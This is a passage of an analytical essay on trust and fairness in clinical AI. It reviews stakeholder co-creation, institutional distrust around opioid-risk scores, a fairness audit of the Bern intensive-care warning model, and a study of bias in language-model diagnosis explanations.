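Part of Blasimme's answer to such problems is to give the people affected a say while a technology is still being developed. *Stuck in translation* (Landers, Vayena and colleagues, 2023, with Blasimme as last author) draws on a Swiss project in which 46 participants added about 1,500 notes to a shared online mind map over more than 100 sessions. The paper sorts the obstacles to responsible digital health into three clusters.

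One problem is poor collaboration. Hospitals, start-ups, insurers and drug companies depend on each other's data and money but have little incentive to work together, and in dealing with one another they lose sight of patients. Another is a lack of ethical awareness among innovators, whose early design choices can affect thousands of people. One researcher described an app for diagnosing asthma whose accuracy depended heavily on the age and quality of the phone, so people with old phones would get worse diagnoses. The last is a lack of suitable regulation. The head of one start-up still didn't know how regulators would classify its product, and other start-ups had advised avoiding the heavily regulated routes as far as possible.

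Landers, Blasimme and Vayena (2024), in *Sync fast and solve things*, drew three groups of remedies from the same mind map. In "inclusive co-creation", patients, citizens and regulators help shape a product from the start, including its business model and how it stores data. "Responsive regulation" means regulators talk to developers early and use sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under close supervision while the regulator tries out new rules. "Value-driven innovation" covers ethical training for developers, and investors who reward responsible companies.

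Half of the participants came from start-ups, investors, innovation hubs, and companies that make drugs or medical devices. Hospitals and patient organisations each supplied 4%, or about two people, so the recommendation to give patients a larger role came mostly from others. Much of the complaint about regulation came from people whom regulators supervise, and some of the proposed remedies, such as self-regulation, would suit them. They may still be right, but Landers and colleagues rightly caution that self-regulation needs capable regulators who can step in when companies fail to meet their obligations.

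*The case for inclusive co-creation in digital health innovation*, a 2024 editorial, criticised the exclusion of health care practitioners from innovation and warned that tools made without them risk being clinically irrelevant. Blasimme, Landers and Vayena (2025), in *Fostering inclusive co-creation in digital health*, largely agreed. They explained that their project had begun during the pandemic, when practitioners had little time, and that few had shown interest. Six of the 46 participants were trained doctors, some still practising, but they took part in other roles, such as business leaders. Their candid reply shows that the people co-creation most needs are often too busy or too ill to take part.

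### Whether consultation improves the system

The 2018 review listed stakeholder engagement among the enablers of trust, which is a reason to be careful with it. Suppose the maker of the popular dose calculator invites twelve users to workshops. They ask for and get larger type, fewer reminders and a friendlier tone. They feel that the company listens, and they tell their friends. The app still recommends too much insulin to people with poor kidneys, because nobody at the workshops had kidney disease or knew to ask about it. The consultation has increased acceptance of the app and trust in it, but has also made the app slightly more dangerous by bringing in new users.

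Part of the case for involvement is open to this objection. In 2023 Landers and colleagues argued that digital health depends on widespread adoption, that a lack of trust can slow adoption, and that the field therefore needs responsible innovation to progress. A company that cared only about adoption could accept this whole argument and hold the workshops just as described.

The papers' reply is that co-creation has to change the product. In 2024 Landers and colleagues distinguished co-creation from one-way user feedback, and expected it to reveal problems developers had overlooked and to stop harmful ideas at the design stage. Blasimme and colleagues want practitioners to test, monitor and adapt digital tools, and want sandboxes to give marginalized people a "concrete influence" on how companies create and validate them. A kidney specialist who tested the dose calculator on her own patients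 would probably find the fault within weeks.

This answers the objection in principle, but whether it works in practice is unknown, and the paper calls for research to test how effective the practices are. Amann and colleagues cite a review in which involving stakeholders led to more comprehensive ethical guidelines for AI, but that doesn't show that involving them leads to better doses.

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), a statement by 18 experts, defines trust in an AI system as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This definition helps show what such research should look for. The twelve users' trust comes from the workshops and would be just as high if the doses were worse. If the specialist came to trust the system, her trust would depend on the doses she had checked. So when a company reports that it consulted patients, it is worth asking what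 those patients could examine and what changed as a result.

### Institutions that patients have reason to distrust

All of this assumes that people are willing to take part. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, discuss patients who have good reason not to. They argue that when Black patients in the United States distrust medical AI, we should ask whether the institution deserves that distrust, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a fault in the patients that better communication could correct.

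De Proost and Pozzi build on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust. For Hawley, to trust people is to rely on them to do something while believing that they have a commitment to do it, and to distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. If a colleague often shares her leftover lunch and one day doesn't, nobody should distrust her, because she never committed to bringing lunch for two. Hawley applied this account only to individuals, but De Proost and Pozzi extend it to institutions, which can also have commitments. This fills the gap Hatherley left by setting institutional trust aside.

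Patients can distrust a hospital and still rely on it because they are ill and have nowhere else to go. Distrust can also be justified when a commitment that ought to exist is missing, for example when a health system isn't committed to treating a group of patients properly.

De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. They report that clinicians often give such a score more credit than the patient's own account of the pain. Patients have no effective way to find out what raised their score or to clear their record. De Proost and Pozzi call this institutional opacity. A more explainable model would remove only part of it, because the rest comes from bureaucracy, hierarchy and jargon.

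A patient in severe pain will go to the emergency department whether or not it uses the software, so her visit is no evidence that the score is any good.

De Proost and Pozzi sometimes make the 2018 review's mistake in reverse. They present distrustworthiness as a property of institutions, but one of their two conditions for it is that patients distrust an institution they rely on, and the other can be met by a *perceived* lack of commitment. A hospital could treat everyone well and still meet both conditions because of what another hospital did years ago. Patients' distrust would then be understandable, and even reasonable given what they know, but it wouldn't show that this hospital deserves it. The stronger evidence that NarxCare is distrustworthy is that patients can't correct their records, which is true regardless of how anyone feels about it.

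Co-creation is only a partial answer to this. Blasimme and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on background conditions, "including issues of equity and structural injustice", but they don't say what to do where those conditions are bad. As first steps, De Proost and Pozzi suggest that the institution acknowledge the wrongs it has done, adapt its standards to individual patients, and value what different patients can contribute. They don't think it should try to get rid of distrust as such, because distrust can protect people from further harm.

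Together, the two papers suggest that a hospital with an opioid score could ask pain patients to help decide how doctors use it. The hospital would have to give these patients the power to change things, since inviting them to comment on the wording would only confirm what many of them already think. They would probably begin by asking to see their own scores and to have the errors in their records corrected.

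## How a clinical model can be tested for fairness and monitored in use

A pain patient who has seen her opioid score will probably ask what raised it. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues argued that medicine needs answers to such questions, and that omitting explainability from clinical decision support systems "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine". Five years later, Blasimme and another group of colleagues put more weight on measuring how often a model is right, and for which patients.

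### What explanations can do

Amann and colleagues distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single prediction. Doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test depends on, but they can't explain an individual result. For an AI model, developers can often rank the inputs by overall importance and also list the ones that drove one patient's prediction.

The argument for requiring explanations uses four principles of medical ethics. Patients can't exercise their autonomy if nobody can tell them what a recommendation depends on. For instance, a model may be optimized for survival when the patient cares more about suffering less. To benefit patients and avoid harming them, a doctor who disagrees with the model needs some basis for deciding which of them is wrong. Justice requires finding bias, and explanations can help with that.

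Explanations can also expose faults before a model reaches patients. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built a model that seemed very good at picking out high-risk patients from X-rays, but it did badly outside that hospital. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients. An explanation showing which parts of the image the model relied on could have revealed this. Amann and colleagues grant that explanations help much less with random errors, and that good performance can be enough where no explanation is possible.

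Hoche and colleagues describe explainable AI as opaque systems that analyse other opaque systems. They write that it can help find bias, but that someone still has to test the model on each group of patients and keep checking its performance in use. A hospital can require both explanations and tests, so the two positions are compatible as advice, but they differ on how far anyone can rely on an explanation. The 2020 paper treats some simpler models as explainable by nature, while the 2025 paper denies that AI can be interpretable by design in a way that guarantees fairness. If the later paper is right, the argument from justice is weaker, because the explanation of why the model failed someone might be wrong.

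A 2025 review of 34 publications, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found no consensus on whether explainability is necessary and no trend towards one. The reviewers mostly doubt that it is. They point out that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses of unknown cause, and that testers can measure bias in a model that nobody can explain. They also complain that many authors treat an unexplainable model as if it made decisions alone.

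These are good replies, but their mathematical argument is less convincing. They reason that the best explainable model can't outperform the best model of any kind, so requiring explainability can never improve performance. This is true of the best possible models, but developers have to choose among the models they have, and at Mount Sinai an explanation could have helped them reject a bad one.

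The reviewers also cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. This casts doubt on the hope that doctors will use explanations to catch errors. Amann and colleagues expected explanations to strengthen clinicians' trust, but if an explanation makes a doctor more confident in both right and wrong predictions, it increases acceptance without benefiting patients.

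### A warning model from Bern

Hoche and colleagues drew their framework from work on one model, which warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. It uses data that the university hospital in Bern collected from 2008 to 2016. Every five minutes the model scores the patient's risk of failure in the next 12 hours. The model raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold and otherwise gives no feedback.

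Many of the detailed results come from *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024), which audited this model and introduced a free tool for checking the fairness of medical warning systems. Blasimme supervised and commented on that work.

The first step in the framework is to look for likely sources of bias. The data may include too few patients from a group, or that group's measurements may be missing more often. A model may use a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity in a way that discriminates, although removing the attribute can make predictions worse. The label, which defines what counts as a failure during training, may suit some patients better than others.

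The Bern data had a problem of this last kind. Nobody had recorded which patients were in circulatory failure, so the developers counted patients as in failure if their blood lactate was above 2 mmol/L and their mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, a definition that clinicians had approved. But doctors give neurological patients drugs to keep their blood pressure up, so these patients could be in circulatory failure with a pressure above that cutoff. In the *FAMEWS* audit, the median pressure of neurological patients was 14 mmHg higher than that of other patients.

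### Choosing a measure of fairness

The next step is to decide what should be equal between groups. Three measures matter most here:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real failures that the model predicts: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without a failure in which the model raises an alarm anyway: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).
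- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives).

These measures can't all be equal when one group has more failures than another, except in special cases, such as when a model never raises a false alarm. For example, two wards might have 1,000 patients each, and a model might have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both.

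| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a failure | 200 | 50 |
| Failures predicted (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms (10% of the rest) | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 160 / 240 = 67% | 40 / 135 = 30% |

To give ward B the same precision as ward A without missing more failures, the developers would have to cut ward B's false alarms from 95 to 20. Its false positive rate would then fall to about 2% and no longer equal ward A's.

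Developers therefore have to choose a fairness criterion, and Hoche and colleagues want the clinical task to guide that choice. They chose equal true positive rates across patient groups, known as equal opportunity, because a missed circulatory failure can kill, while a false alarm mostly wastes time. They counted a failure as predicted if the model raised at least one alarm in the 12 hours before it. This definition greatly affects the true positive rate, because the model in the audit raised an alarm at only about a fifth of the time points at which it should have, but warned of about 80% of failures.

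They also define "equalized odds" as groups having the same AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This could mislead readers, because the usual definition, as in *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025), requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. AUROC measures how well a model ranks risks across all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one. In Bern, the AUROC was 0.023 higher for neurological patients than for everyone else, while the share of failures predicted was 0.346 lower. A developer who checked only AUROC would have thought the model slightly favoured neurological patients.

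### Comparing the groups

To measure a gap, the researchers draw 100 random samples of patients from the test data, each as large as the original, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all. They compute the measure in each sample for the group and for everyone else, and subtract one median from the other:

Δ = median{metric(Sₙ ∩ G)} − median{metric(Sₙ ∩ Ḡ)}

Here Sₙ is the nth sample, G is the group and Ḡ is everyone outside it.

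The model predicted 79.3% of men's failures and 81.6% of women's. Hoche and colleagues describe this gap as 23 more missed failures among 1,000 men than among 1,000 women with the same number of failures, but that figure is correct only if each group had 1,000 failures. About 24% of the men in the test data had a failure, so if each of them had only one, the model would miss about five or six more failures per 1,000 men admitted than it would at the women's rate.

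The authors call this gap small but statistically significant, and think it could be ethically acceptable. The significance is doubtful. Their test compares the 100 results for men with the 100 for women and gives a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. But all the samples come from the same patients, so drawing more of them would make almost any gap look significant without adding evidence. If we count one failure for each of the 393 women and 780 men affected, the standard error of the gap is about 0.024, as large as the gap itself, so the difference may well be due to chance.

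A large difference can also fail to reach statistical significance. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) reports that a warning model for a children's intensive care unit predicted 83% of critical events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The researchers concluded that the model was fair because the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). That gap is more than ten times the one between men and women in Bern, but a test can easily miss a serious problem in such a small group.

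### Deciding which gaps to correct

Hoche and colleagues ask developers to judge whether a gap is acceptable by considering its size, how many patients it affects, how common the condition is among them, and how badly an error could hurt them. They set no numerical threshold. Some gaps reflect biology and aren't unfair, but developers should still document them so that clinicians know where the model is weak.

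This is reasonable, because a gap that would be trivial in an app for hay fever could be lethal in intensive care. But it also makes it easy for developers to excuse whatever gap they find. For example, the model predicted 75.1% of failures in patients under 50, 5.6 percentage points less than in other patients. The authors consider lower recall acceptable in younger patients, who they say face less risk of serious harm from the model's errors, but they give no figures for that risk. Developers could guard against such excuses by deciding, before they see the results, how large a gap they would accept for that model and why.

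Correcting a model for fairness also requires a goal. The egalitarian principle is to minimise the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, and the maximin principle is to do the most possible for the worst-off group. The two can lead to different choices of model. Suppose recall is 85% for one group and 60% for another. One correction changes these to 70% and 65%, and a second changes them to 85% and 68%. The first is better on the egalitarian principle because the gap is smaller, although both groups have lower recall than under the second. The second is better on the maximin principle because the worst-off group has higher recall. Hoche and colleagues allow either goal, but they don't want a correction to lower overall accuracy much or push a model below the standard of care.

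### Whether the correction worked

Developers can correct a model before training (for example, by changing labels or giving some patients more weight), during training, or afterwards by adjusting its scores. The authors followed maximin and focused on the neurological patients, whose recall was by far the lowest. Neither adjusting these patients' scores nor training separate models helped. The authors then changed the label by raising the pressure threshold for this group by 10 mmHg. Recall rose from 0.48 to 0.631 and the largest gap fell from 0.346 to 0.185, but results for respiratory patients got slightly worse.

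These figures probably aren't comparable. Recall is the share of failures that the model predicts, and the label determines what counts as a failure. With a higher threshold, some periods that used to count as safe count as failures. Hoche and colleagues don't report the recall of both versions of the model on the same set of failures.

In an invented example, a model predicts 48 of the 100 failures under the old label. The new label adds 60 milder failures, of which the model predicts 53. Recall rises from 0.48 to 0.631 (101 / 160), although the model still misses the same 52 original failures.

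The new model may still be much better. If the old label was wrong for these patients, 0.48 was never a good measure of how well the model served them, and fixing the label was right. But the rise to 0.631 doesn't show how many more patients in danger would get a warning. To find out, clinicians could review neurological patients' records without seeing the model's output and mark the real failures. The researchers could then test both versions of the model against the clinicians' findings.

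The definition of the old label is also somewhat uncertain. The model comes from *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, by Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021). *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023) describes the benchmark as also counting a patient as failing if lactate is high and doctors are giving a drug that raises blood pressure, whatever the pressure is. Hoche and colleagues mention only the pressure. If they used the full rule, a neurological patient with high lactate who was on such a drug already counted as failing, and the new threshold would change nothing for that patient.

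### When staff rely on the model too much or too little

Even a model that performs equally well for every group can lead to unequal health. The patients at a new hospital may differ from those in the training data, and staff may use the model differently for different patients. Hoche and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a model's output, and dismissal bias, the tendency to ignore it, for example after too many false alarms. Some of the stroke survivors and professionals feared that users would rely too much on the model.

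In the audit, the false positive rate was below 1%. Because most of the time no failure is coming, even this low rate produces many false alarms, and about 44% of the alarms were false. Among neurological patients, about 61% were counted as false, although the faulty label may have made some correct alarms look wrong. The nurses who look after these patients therefore have the most reason to start ignoring the alarms.

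Hoche and colleagues think automation bias is a low risk for this model, because a false alarm is unlikely to hurt anyone. They overlook the risk that a nurse who trusts the model will check a patient less often when no alarm has gone off. Before the correction, the model missed about half the failures in neurological patients.

The original model predicted about 48 of every 100 failures in neurological patients and 83 of every 100 in other patients. If nurses would notice 70 of every 100 in time without the model, relying on it completely would lead them to catch 22 fewer per 100 in neurological patients and 13 more in other patients. Their acceptance of the model would be equally high for both groups, but it would harm the neurological patients. If the nurses ignored the model completely, the other patients would lose the benefit. Patients are helped when staff rely on the model where it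 is accurate and keep checking where it isn't, and counting how often staff use the model can't show whether they do this.

Under the framework, hospitals should therefore record how often staff follow the model, what they do as a result and how patients fare, and compare these results between groups. Groups can also differ in how early the alarm comes. For failures that began six to twelve hours into the stay, neurological patients had a median warning of about two and a half hours, four hours less than other patients. When monitoring shows a problem, the hospital can retrain the model on data from its own patients, restrict the model's use or retrain the staff.

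### What the Bern data can't show

The data come from one 60-bed unit. *ricu* (2021), a guide to software for intensive care data, notes that they cover almost 34,000 admissions but contain no discharge information and record deaths only within the unit. They also contain nothing on ethnicity or income, so nobody can use them to check whether the model works equally well for Black and white patients, for example.

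Hoche and colleagues acknowledge the missing information and want hospitals to monitor these groups once the model is in use. That is better than nothing, but monitoring would reveal a gap only after it had harmed patients. A hospital could avoid this by running the model for some months without showing its alarms to staff, then comparing the results across groups before anyone relies on it.

The authors use the single hospital only to illustrate the framework, and none of their recommendations is specific to intensive care. This is a fair defence of the framework as a list of things to check, but the paper has no results from patients treated with the model's help, so it can't show whether following the framework makes patients healthier. Such results can be collected. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, a trade press article, describes a study of CHARTwatch, a warning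 system on the general wards of a large hospital. Researchers compared its predictions, the care patients received and their outcomes across groups that included homeless people and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

### Language models that explain diagnoses

Blasimme also co-authored *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models for bias and examined how well they explain a diagnosis to a patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, both since superseded, 156 prompts that varied the patient's age, sex, education, region of origin and illness. They asked the model in each prompt to speak to the patient as a doctor would.

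The researchers used five standard formulas, based on features such as word and sentence length, to estimate how hard the answers were to read. On average, the text suited readers in US grades 9 to 13, well above the recommended grades 6 to 8. But this average includes answers for patients with medical degrees. For patients with a high school education or less, one formula put Claude's answers at grade 6.8 and GPT-4o's at 8.3, much closer to the target.

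They also had the two models rate the answers for empathy on a scale from 1 to 3. Ratings for showing an understanding of the patient's feelings were high throughout. Ratings for sharing those feelings were highest for Alzheimer's disease and lowest for chronic heart disease. Answers to patients with medical training showed less warmth. Some of this variation may be appropriate, since the prompts described Alzheimer's as incurable and the heart disease as manageable.

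The models' ratings are also unreliable. The two models agreed poorly with each other, and GPT-4o rated its own answers higher than human readers did. The human readers, four members of the research team, found GPT-4o's answers to African women less warm than those to European women, but neither model's ratings showed this difference. With so few readers and answers, this is weak evidence of bias, but it is a good reason not to rely on one language model to judge whether another is fair.

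Yao and colleagues note that empathy can help build trust and make patients more likely to follow advice. That would help patients if the diagnosis were right, but a warm, simple explanation of a wrong diagnosis would win trust just as well. The study included no patients, and Yao and colleagues say that readability formulas can't show whether people understand a text. A hospital could check whether patients understand by asking them to explain in their own words their illness and what they should do next.
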